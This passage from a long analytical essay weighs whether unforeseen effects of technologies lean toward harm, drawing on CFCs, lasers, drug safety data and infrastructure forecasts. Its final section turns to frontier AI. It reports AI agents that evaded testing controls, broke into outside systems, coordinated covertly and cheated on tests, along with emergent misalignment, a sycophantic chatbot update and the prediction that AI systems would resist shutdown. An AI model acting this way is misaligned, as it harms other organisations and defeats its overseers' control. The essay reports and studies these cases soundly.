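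These cases are good evidence that predictions of harm can be exaggerated, but weaker evidence about surprises, because someone had predicted the harms. Nearly all of them also involve communication or information, where people can usually tell fairly soon whether they dislike the result. Examples such as leaded gasoline and asbestos would have been less reassuring.

It is also unclear what some of the adjustments achieved. When Google introduced Gmail in 2004, critics objected that it would scan users' messages to choose advertisements. Thierer reports that users adapted their expectations of privacy in exchange for a free service with plenty of storage. That may have been a fair bargain. But people can get used to a loss without stopping it, and the average in the earlier example was +3.5 only because people stopped their losses.

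Thierer accepts that precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things that governments reasonably restrict. These conditions would exclude most of the cases in which adaptation fails. Nobody can show that an unforeseen harm is highly probable, and people have some chance of noticing and stopping an immediate harm. Damage to the ozone layer was neither probable, as far as anyone knew, nor immediate. An exception better suited to surprises would depend on whether people would notice a harm in time to stop it.

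By that standard, permissionless innovation is a reasonable default for a new phone app, which most users can delete, but a poor one for large-scale solar geoengineering. Scientists might need years to distinguish a harmful side effect from ordinary weather variation, and if governments stopped suddenly, the warming they had been holding back would return. The case for small outdoor tests is stronger because their effects would soon fade, but they would reveal little about the global climate.

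## What does the record of past technologies show?

None of the arguments so far includes a figure for how unforeseen consequences turn out on average. Friedman's demand for a reliable tally applies both to Bocconi University's claim that most unexpected consequences are negative and to Hirschman's view that harmful ones are occasional. Researchers have made tallies for a few kinds of change, including new drugs and large construction projects, but fair tallies are hard to make.

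### Why a count is hard

People record harms more carefully than benefits. If a drug injures patients, doctors file reports, lawyers sue, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may issue a public warning, but no agency issues a notice when a drug has an unexpected benefit. Harms with identifiable victims are also better recorded than harms spread thinly over millions of people. Andrews points out that courts usually require evidence of harm before they act, and that legislators normally take up a problem only after it has attracted headlines and organized advocates.

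Good surprises can also go uncounted because people turn them into intended uses. Pfizer developed sildenafil to treat chest pain. It did little for that, but men in the trials reported erections, and in 1998 the company launched the drug as Viagra. Someone who starts counting at the launch will see only a product that does what its maker intended.

Some harms remembered as surprises were more widely foreseen than is usually assumed, including leaded gasoline, which is on Bocconi University's list. When General Motors engineers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engine knock, doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Several workers who made the additive died in 1924, and the next year public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison people in the streets. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and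 sales continued for decades. Nobody then knew how much damage small doses do to children's brains. But most of the harm came from a known risk that officials had judged too small to act on, so it is doubtful that leaded gasoline belongs in a count of unforeseen effects.

The answer also depends on when the effects are judged. In a 1979 discussion printed in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980), Hirschman reported the economist Christopher Freeman's view that 1950s fears of automation destroying jobs had been exaggerated. Freeman thought the young computer industry had been creating employment then, but that the fears might come true now that the industry had matured. Harvey Brooks, another participant, objected that Freeman was looking at one industry when he should have been looking at the rest of the economy. The same warning could therefore count as a false alarm or as good foresight,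 depending on the year and on which jobs were included.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the laser

In the 1920s refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. Thomas Midgley, who had also discovered the lead additive, proposed CFCs in 1928 as a safe replacement. He demonstrated their safety to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and exhaling over a candle, which went out. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam as well.

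In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory, and thought them harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what eventually happened to them. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then loses that oxygen atom in a second reaction. It can repeat this cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

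Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans a few years later. A second surprise came in 1985, when British researchers reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. No one had predicted a loss nearly that large, because the models had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

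Giving up CFCs also had unforeseen effects. Companies found substitutes faster than many had expected. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so a treaty meant to protect the ozone layer also slowed global warming. But some of the substitutes were strong greenhouse gases too, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down.

The unforeseen harm from CFCs is hard to judge because so much depended on chance. A 2009 simulation led by NASA scientists suggested that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065 if nobody had restricted CFCs. If Molina and Rowland had chosen another research topic, governments might have acted years later, and CFCs would have done far more damage. A tally of consequences includes only what happened, so it can make a technology look safer than it was.

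The laser's largest benefits were unforeseen. When Theodore Maiman built the first one in 1960, newspapers wrote about death rays, and people in the field joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Charles Townes, who had worked out the principle with Arthur Schawlow, recalled that patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories at first saw no point in patenting it, because light had never been important in communications.

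Surgeons were using lasers on patients' eyes within two years, and supermarkets were using them to read barcodes by 1974. But their most valuable use was probably in communications, which the lawyers had dismissed. This required glass fibre clear enough to carry light over long distances, which researchers at Corning produced in 1970. In the mid-1960s the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, laid in 1988, could carry about 40,000.

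Both surprises took decades to appear, but CFCs did their damage without further human action once they were in the air, whereas people had to do a great deal more work to get the benefits of the laser. This difference affects which invention gets the credit. A historian of CFCs will certainly blame them for the ozone hole, but a historian of communications may treat cheap long-distance calls as the planned result of glass fibre rather than an unplanned result of the laser. Tallies that trace harms back to their source but credit benefits to the latest invention will make early inventions look worse than they were.

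### Rogers's generalization and Tenner's revenge effects

Writers can reach opposite conclusions by choosing different examples, so a pattern across many cases would be better evidence. The sociologist Everett Rogers proposed one in *Diffusion of Innovations*, his textbook on how new ideas and tools spread. He held that an innovation's undesirable, indirect and unanticipated consequences usually go together, as do its desirable, direct and anticipated ones.

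One of his main examples came from the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who studied the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people in northern Australia. Older men had owned the stone axes, and women and younger men had to ask to borrow them. Missionaries then handed out steel axes to people of all ages and both sexes, expecting that a better tool would raise living standards. Older men began borrowing axes from women and boys, which undermined their authority, and the trading partnerships that had supplied the stone declined.

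Even if Rogers was right that undesirable and unanticipated consequences go together, it doesn't follow that most unanticipated consequences are bad. Suppose an innovation has 100 anticipated consequences, 90 of them desirable, and 100 unanticipated ones, 60 of them desirable. Then 40% of the unanticipated consequences are undesirable, compared with 10% of the anticipated ones, but most of the unanticipated ones are still desirable. Unanticipated consequences are almost bound to be undesirable more often than anticipated ones, because people rarely adopt an innovation unless they expect its direct effects to be desirable.

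Rogers relied mainly on case studies, and he acknowledged that there were few of them. He thought researchers in his field had a "pro-innovation bias", meaning that they assumed everyone should adopt an innovation quickly, so they studied how innovations spread and seldom studied what happened afterwards. This gap could hide many harms. But the few available cases could also overstate harm, because an anthropologist is more likely to write about a village that an innovation has thrown into disorder than about one where a new axe just made it easier to cut wood.

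Edward Tenner collected a larger set of examples in *Why Things Bite Back*. He calls them *revenge effects*, and Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge* describes four kinds:

- *Repeating.* Better household appliances led to higher standards of cleanliness, so people spend as much time on housework as before.
- *Recomplicating.* A light that works only through an app is harder for a visitor to turn on than one with a switch.
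- *Regenerating.* Pesticides kill a pest's natural enemies or leave behind resistant pests.
- *Rearranging.* Air conditioning cools subway trains but heats the platforms.

Tenner doesn't count every drawback as a revenge effect. If safety rules make flying more expensive, that is a trade-off. But if a rule that infants must have their own seats led families to drive instead, more children might die on the roads than the rule saved in the air. That would be a revenge effect, because the rule would have defeated its own purpose. According to Farnam Street, a technology can have a revenge effect even if it reverses the benefit for only a small group of users. For example, the light touch of laptop keys gave some typists wrist injuries that heavier typewriters had helped prevent.

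The examples of revenge effects show where to look for unforeseen harm. Tenner argues that solving acute problems tends to produce chronic ones, and that people respond better to a plane crash than to harm that accumulates slowly. This fits the earlier point that tests and customers catch fast harms and miss slow ones. But revenge effects are harmful by definition, so a list of them can't show what proportion of surprises are harmful. Some are also tiny compared with the technology's benefits. Smoke alarms and X-rays each cause a few cancers a year, according to Farnam Street, but save many more lives.

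### New drugs

Drugs offer a better test, because regulators keep a complete list of the ones they approve. Nicholas Downing and colleagues took all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. According to PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, they counted 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and 59 safety communications after approval. These 123 safety events affected 71 drugs, or 32%.

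Among drugs that had safety events after FDA approval, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Events were more frequent for psychiatric drugs and for drugs given accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on less complete evidence.

About a third of new drugs later had a safety problem serious enough for the FDA to act, but the FDA withdrew only 3 of the 222, or 1.4%, over safety. In the other cases, regulators apparently thought the drug's benefits still outweighed its harms for at least some patients. Not every event was strictly a surprise, since a new boxed warning may only highlight a risk that doctors already knew about.

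The figure depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and reports later safety actions for 36 of them (69%). Most of these were additions to the "warnings and precautions" on the label, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. By their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had an event.

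*Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviews 24 studies that Korea required after drugs were approved. In one, 3.1% of patients had a suspected reaction that wasn't on the drug's label, but the overall conclusion was that there was no significant new information. In the 22 studies that measured effectiveness, the drugs worked about as well as the original trials had indicated.

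The length of follow-up also matters, because a five-year study would miss most new boxed warnings on drugs. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and that only half of new boxed warnings come in the first seven years.

Drugs can have unforeseen benefits too. Researchers searched the literature for new uses of 29 new drugs in the five years after the FDA approved them in 1998. They found 143 new uses. Practising doctors had discovered 82 of these (57%) independently of drug companies and universities. This kind of learning by users can make unforeseen consequences better on average.

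Good surprises seem more common than bad ones in the two studies, with about 4.9 new uses per drug in five years, against 0.55 safety events per drug over a median of nearly twelve years. But a new use was counted when somebody reported it, whereas a safety event was counted only if a regulator acted. Many of the reported uses may not work. If only one in nine did, the numbers of good and bad surprises per drug would be about equal.

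Even a fair count of good and bad surprises wouldn't settle which kind has the larger effect. In the late 1950s a German company sold thalidomide as a sedative, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it. In 1964 a doctor in Jerusalem gave it to a leprosy patient who couldn't sleep, and found that it cleared up painful sores caused by the disease. Doctors later found that it also helps people with a cancer of the bone marrow. That makes two good surprises and one bad one, but nobody would describe thalidomide's history as mostly good. The cancer drugs show the same mixture of harm and benefit on a smaller scale. Of the 36 that had safety actions, 9 later received accelerated approval for additional uses.

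### Large projects and the hiding hand

Albert Hirschman, who criticized the perversity thesis, also offered a theory of why surprises might be good. In a 1967 study of 11 development projects, he proposed the principle of the *hiding hand*, which holds that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them. They would never start if they knew about the difficulties, but once committed they find solutions, and the project turns out as well as they had hoped or better.

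One of Hirschman’s favourite examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) recounts that, as the mill was starting up, 85% of the bamboo forest meant to supply it died. The managers found other sources of pulp and ended up with more varied supplies. But the mill later failed, which weakens the example as support for his theory.

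Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the idea on 2,062 projects in 104 countries. They compared each project's construction cost with the estimate made when the decision to build was taken, and its first-year use (passengers on a railway, for example) with the forecast. If Hirschman was right, benefits should typically have exceeded their forecast by a larger percentage than costs exceeded their estimate. Only 327 projects had data for both comparisons, and benefits had the larger overrun in 22% of them.

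| Project type | Actual cost, as % of estimate | Actual use, as % of forecast | Projects where benefits overran more than costs | Forecast benefits needed per $1 of forecast cost to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 196% | 89% | 18% | $2.20 |
| Rail | 140% | 66% | 17% | $2.12 |
| Power plants | 136% | 94% | 26% | $1.45 |
| Bridges | 132% | 96% | 38% | $1.38 |
| Roads | 124% | 96% | 25% | $1.29 |
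| All eight types | 139% | 90% | 22% | $1.54 |

The last column follows from the first two figures in each row. A typical rail project, for instance, needed forecast benefits of more than twice its forecast cost to be worth building. Planners did not seem to learn from experience, since cost overruns showed no trend over eight decades and the shortfall in benefits grew slightly.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein assign 78% of projects to a "malevolent" hiding hand, but that group includes some good ones, because their test compares percentage changes in costs and benefits instead of net gains. Suppose planners expect costs of 100 and benefits of 200, for a net gain of 100. If costs rise by 40% and benefits by 35%, the net gain is 270 − 140 = 130. The project has done better than planned but still counts as malevolent, as does one that goes exactly to plan.

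In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018), Ika criticized Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* for ignoring projects' unintended effects and their costs and benefits over their whole lives. Ika instead examined 161 World Bank projects and took success despite bad management as a sign of the hiding hand. Such projects were about four times as common as projects that were badly managed and failed.

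Flyvbjerg (2018) replied in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that Ika's data came from project supervisors, who each rated a familiar project from memory. People tend to remember outcomes as better than they were, and supervisors have an interest in saying their projects succeeded. He also objected that Ika counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success and only three as failure.

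The objection about memory is serious, but the one about the scale accounts for little of Ika's result. If supervisors had answered at random, the chance of bad management with a successful project would be 3/7 × 4/7, or 24%, and the chance of failure in both would be 3/7 × 3/7, or 18%. The hiding hand would then look 1.3 times as common as failure in both, whereas Ika found it four times as common. A larger problem for both sides is that roughly 85% of his sample fits neither theory, since only 3% of the projects failed in both respects and about four times as many fit the hiding hand.

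Flyvbjerg cites a review of transport projects by the economist Roger Vickerman, who found that wider effects, where they exist, typically add 10–20% to a project's benefits. Adding 20% to the average project's benefits would raise them from 90% of the forecast to 108%, still well below the 139% for costs. Lepenies (2018) objects that a large statistical sample is the wrong way to judge Hirschman's qualitative work. But Hirschman wrote that people "typically" behave this way, and testing that claim requires counting cases.

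Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins then got nearly the opposite result from 43 dams that the World Bank financed. They used estimates of each dam's net economic value before and after construction, which is closer to what K measures. The benevolent hiding hand appeared in 33% of the dams and the malevolent one in 21%. The first group gained a total of $11.3 billion and the second lost $2.3 billion. They also cite Bhutan's Chukha dam, which is not included in these totals. It cost 159% more than planned in real terms but was still worth more than it cost.

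Part of the difference is probably due to which dams each study could include. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins began with 57 suitable dams but dropped 14 for lack of information. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think badly run projects are the least likely to release data, so the missing dams may have been worse than the rest. The same bias would make their own sample look better than it should. Still, the two studies disagree so sharply about dams that the choice of measure must matter a lot. A dam that runs over budget and produces a little less electricity than forecast in its first year can be very valuable over fifty years.

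A more basic limitation of these studies is that they provide little evidence about effects that nobody considered, such as a new town growing up around a station or a disease spreading from a reservoir. Planners who forecast 10 million passengers and get 6.6 million have thought of the effect and got its size wrong. That is an error in K, like the disappointments caused by the optimizer's curse. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein believe that many planners introduce such errors deliberately, by understating costs to win approval. The figures are a good reason to distrust an advocate's estimate of K.

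Forecasts aren't biased in every field. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that the few existing studies of US regulations find errors in both directions and no systematic tendency to overestimate net benefits. They attribute this partly to the analysts being insulated from politics. Companies also sometimes find unexpectedly cheap ways to comply, as they did when they had to replace CFCs.

### False alarms

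Advocates of new technologies often point to past warnings that came to nothing. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of governments regulating a risk that was minor or didn't exist, and accepted only 4 as genuine.

One of the four was saccharin. The United States required warning labels on it from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, until scientists showed that the mechanism didn't apply to humans. Another was swine flu. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never arrived. Doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralysing illness, so the precaution itself had an unforeseen harmful consequence.

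Hansen and colleagues collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and asking experts, and judged only four to be real false alarms. The result shows that critics of regulation often chose poor examples. It doesn't show that 95% of warnings are correct, because the 88 were not a random sample of the warnings that governments acted on, and less prominent false alarms may never have attracted a critic. Some of the 84 rejected cases were also still undecided, and others couldn't count as regulatory errors, whether or not the risk was real, because no regulation had followed.

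The study also concerns harms that somebody predicted. If such warnings are usually right, people should take foreseen harms seriously when they estimate K. A different study would be needed to learn how often technologies that nobody warned about later caused harm.

### Software experiments

Software companies come closest to a fair count of gains and losses. They show the old version of a page to some users and a new version to others, chosen at random, and compare the results. They count every change they test and use the same measure for gains and losses.

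Ron Kohavi, who ran product experiments at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2017 that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft helped, a third made no difference and a third made things worse. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing, only 10–20% of experiments had positive results. The people who proposed these changes had expected them to help, so even changes intended to improve a working product usually fail to do so.

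The gains were very uneven. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested a small change to how the site displayed advertising headlines. Managers gave it a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tried it. The change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

A company can keep the changes that succeed and drop the ones that fail, so it profits from experimenting even if the two are equally common. But these experiments typically last a few weeks and measure what the company cares about, such as clicks or revenue. They would miss the harm from a change that slowly made users unhappy, and they would count a change as a success if it tricked people into buying things.

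### How far an average can be read from this

The evidence supports an estimate for only some classes of technology, most clearly new drugs. Serious bad surprises from drugs are common, but they seldom outweigh K by enough for regulators to withdraw the drug. It is still unknown whether surprises from drugs are harmful on average, because nobody has weighed the new uses against the injuries. The result applies only to drugs that have already been through years of trials, not to untested substances.

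For large infrastructure, it is sensible to correct the forecast before deciding whether to build. Someone considering a railway can assume that it will cost 40% more and carry a third fewer passengers than its promoters say, and build it if it still looks worthwhile. The average error matters little for software that a company can withdraw within days.

The record is least informative about long-lasting substances and technologies with global effects, of which CFCs are the best-known example. Companies have sold tens of thousands of chemicals, and very few are known to have caused comparable harm. But researchers have studied most of them much less closely than drugs, so some of the others may have caused harm that no one has detected.

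Even a record of hundreds of technologies may also omit the few extreme cases that determine the average outcome. Suppose researchers thoroughly examined 300 comparable technologies and found no disaster. If each had a 1% chance of causing one, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none (0.99^300). If a disaster did 200 times K in harm, that 1% chance would mean an expected loss of twice K per technology, enough to justify refusing all of them. The record could miss rare, enormous benefits like those of the laser in the same way.

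Solar geoengineering doesn't closely resemble any technology in these tallies. It would be a public project whose promoters might underestimate its costs, and like CFCs it would act on the whole atmosphere. Unlike CFCs, its particles would fall out within a year or two if people stopped adding them. Anyone using history to estimate its unforeseen consequences has to decide which similarities matter most, and different choices will give very different averages.

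## Do the surprises from frontier AI so far lean toward harm?

*Frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, already has a short record, so people can judge it by that record as well as by comparison with drugs, dams and CFCs. To use the record as evidence about unforeseen effects, they have to ask whether anyone foresaw each kind of effect as well as whether it was welcome, because foreseen harms and benefits belong in K.

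### Unwelcome effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published what they called a surprising result. They *fine-tuned* a language model, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. The examples showed an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the model's answers to questions unrelated to code included malicious advice and statements that AI should enslave humans.

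Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and it is probably the clearest unforeseen effect in the record so far. Many people had worried that models might learn bad behaviour, but hardly anyone seems to have expected them to learn it from faulty code. The surprise did little harm, because it appeared in an experiment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. They tried other training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. However, the effect, which had surprised researchers in 2025, was partly predictable by 2026, because the team could use measurements of a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how it would score on particular questions afterwards.

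The second case began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

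OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but they had no test for it before they released the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway, because it did well on other tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. So people inside the company had foreseen this kind of harm but gave it too little weight. They had foreseen less clearly how many people would use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

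OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Quick corrections like this make surprises better on average, but this one didn't come about in the usual way, through customers rejecting what disappoints them. Users' approval in the trial had counted in the update's favour.

The most serious cases involve AI *agents*, models that can take actions such as running programs. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI said the models were running with reduced safeguards and took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

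METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, says in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned channel, and that agents cooperated for days on ways to cheat in the test.

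CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports the company's finding that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company didn't know its own agents were responsible until it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

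Later, an OpenAI agent bypassed controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files, though The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) describes another agent that altered a different organization's database. In December the search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, and related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). If a person sent that agent to steal, the case is a crime committed with a new tool rather than an example of an agent exceeding its instructions.

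### Unexpected results in mathematics and biology

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was asked to resolve it and failed, but produced a different new result, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of the request. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. Two organizations of Lean specialists certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

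OpenAI had announced a comparable result in September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, had found that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". In October the company claimed three more results, including a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound.

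Almost everyone would welcome these results, but AI companies were trying to produce them, and the surprise was how early they came. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested only a month earlier that humans and AI might solve it by 2050. A benefit that arrives decades early shows that people had set K too low, just as a railway with too few passengers shows that planners had set it too high. The byproduct is closer to a real surprise, although it was another theorem, the same kind of result that had been requested.

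The practical value of the proofs is also uncertain. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof establishes those results too. The physicist Edward Witten called the Yang-Mills proof a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. He may be underestimating its effect, as people first did with the laser.

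Checking has been uneven. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge argued that the Lean code for OpenAI's September proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to check that this statement is the real problem, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. Five physicists chosen by OpenAI checked the statement for the Yang-Mills result and said in November that they were satisfied. But they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released when Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental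 physics is trustworthy* appeared.

Frontier AI has also led to disputes over credit. Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he had made with Alpöge. Their work built on a programme that *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) attributes to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Mathematicians working on closely related results had spent months using OpenAI's coding tool, including on unpublished drafts. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not access those mathematicians' private data. However, the company's first account did not rule out that de-identified data from their use of the tool had helped improve its models (Popular AI, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, 2026). There is no proof that the drafts contributed to the result.

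A biological discovery led to a similar argument. In September Anthropic said that about 950 agents had searched genetic data for 21 hours and found an unusual repeating pattern beside the gene for an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had asked only for "interesting new examples" of a family of enzymes and had not specified the pattern. Amodei, the company's chief executive, suspected a new mechanism for gene editing. In Scripps News's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, outside experts said the work was preliminary. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

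Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that he and his colleagues had studied the system for four years and shared key findings with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used his work.

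These disputes matter for judging the size of the benefit as well as who deserves the credit. If Mestre's group was about to publish, Claude brought the discovery forward by months at most. If people would not have proved the Riemann hypothesis until 2050, Claude brought the proof forward by 24 years.

### A feared harm that a trial did not find

Some predicted harms have not appeared when researchers looked for them. One common fear is that AI will help people with no training make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading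 AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial also found signs of a smaller benefit. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

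Results differ sharply for work done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues think such tests miss the practical skill that laboratory work requires.

The trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests, so filters can't explain the small effect. But the models dated from the middle of 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. The result is a reason to lower one estimate of foreseen harm for those older models. It doesn't count as a pleasant surprise here, because the possible harm was already foreseen and was the reason for the trial.

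### What a predicted harm is evidence for

| Effect | Had anyone foreseen this kind of effect? | Was it welcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bad behaviour after narrow training | Apparently not | No, but it appeared in an experiment |
| Sycophantic ChatGPT update | Yes, OpenAI's own staff had | No |
| Agents breaking into outside systems | Yes, many years earlier | No |
| Proofs of famous conjectures | Yes, but people expected them later | Yes |
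| Byproduct of work on the Riemann hypothesis | Only in general terms | Yes |
| DNA pattern beside an enzyme gene | Only in general terms | Yes, if it proves useful |
| Novices making viruses with AI's help | Yes | A trial of 2025 models found no significant effect |

The break-ins are the strongest evidence that frontier AI can be dangerous, but they are poor evidence that unforeseen effects tend to be bad, because Steve Omohundro predicted something close to them in 2008. He argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines unless its designers took special precautions. He reasoned that more resources help with almost any goal, so a system pursuing a goal will tend to seek them whether or not anyone wants it to. The agents in the Hugging Face incident differed from his example in that they had another task and aimed to cheat on a test.

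Suppose Ann thinks 70% of AI's unforeseen effects will be bad, and Ben thinks only 30% will be. Both have read Omohundro and give an 80% chance that agents will break into outside systems. When this happens, it isn't evidence for either view of surprises, because Ann and Ben expected it equally. But if neither of them had thought of emergent misalignment, its discovery favors Ann's view, because she gave a surprise a 70% chance of being bad and Ben gave it 30%. Someone who initially gave each view a 50% chance of being right should now give Ann's 70%. One equally unexpected benefit would bring that back to 50%.

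The confirmed forecast still matters a great deal because Omohundro used the same reasoning to predict that such systems would resist being switched off, and people should now take that possibility more seriously. This lowers K for highly capable agents, and it can justify caution even for someone who thinks surprises are good on average.

If people foresaw the break-ins, that is some reason to trust their general expectation of trouble, as a pessimist might argue. But a fair test of their judgement also has to count their warnings that have not come true, including those that still might.

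A better reply is that nobody foresaw the details. Someone who expected agents to exceed their instructions might not have expected a thousand agents that were meant to work alone to organize themselves. At that level of detail, the incident was a bad surprise. But every proof that AI found also contains steps nobody had thought of, so by the same standard each proof was a good surprise. Describing the harms in detail and the benefits only in outline, or the reverse, would be inconsistent.

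It would help to know more about how the behaviour arose. METR wants independent investigators to find out, among other things, whether an agent's misbehaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### Who reports what

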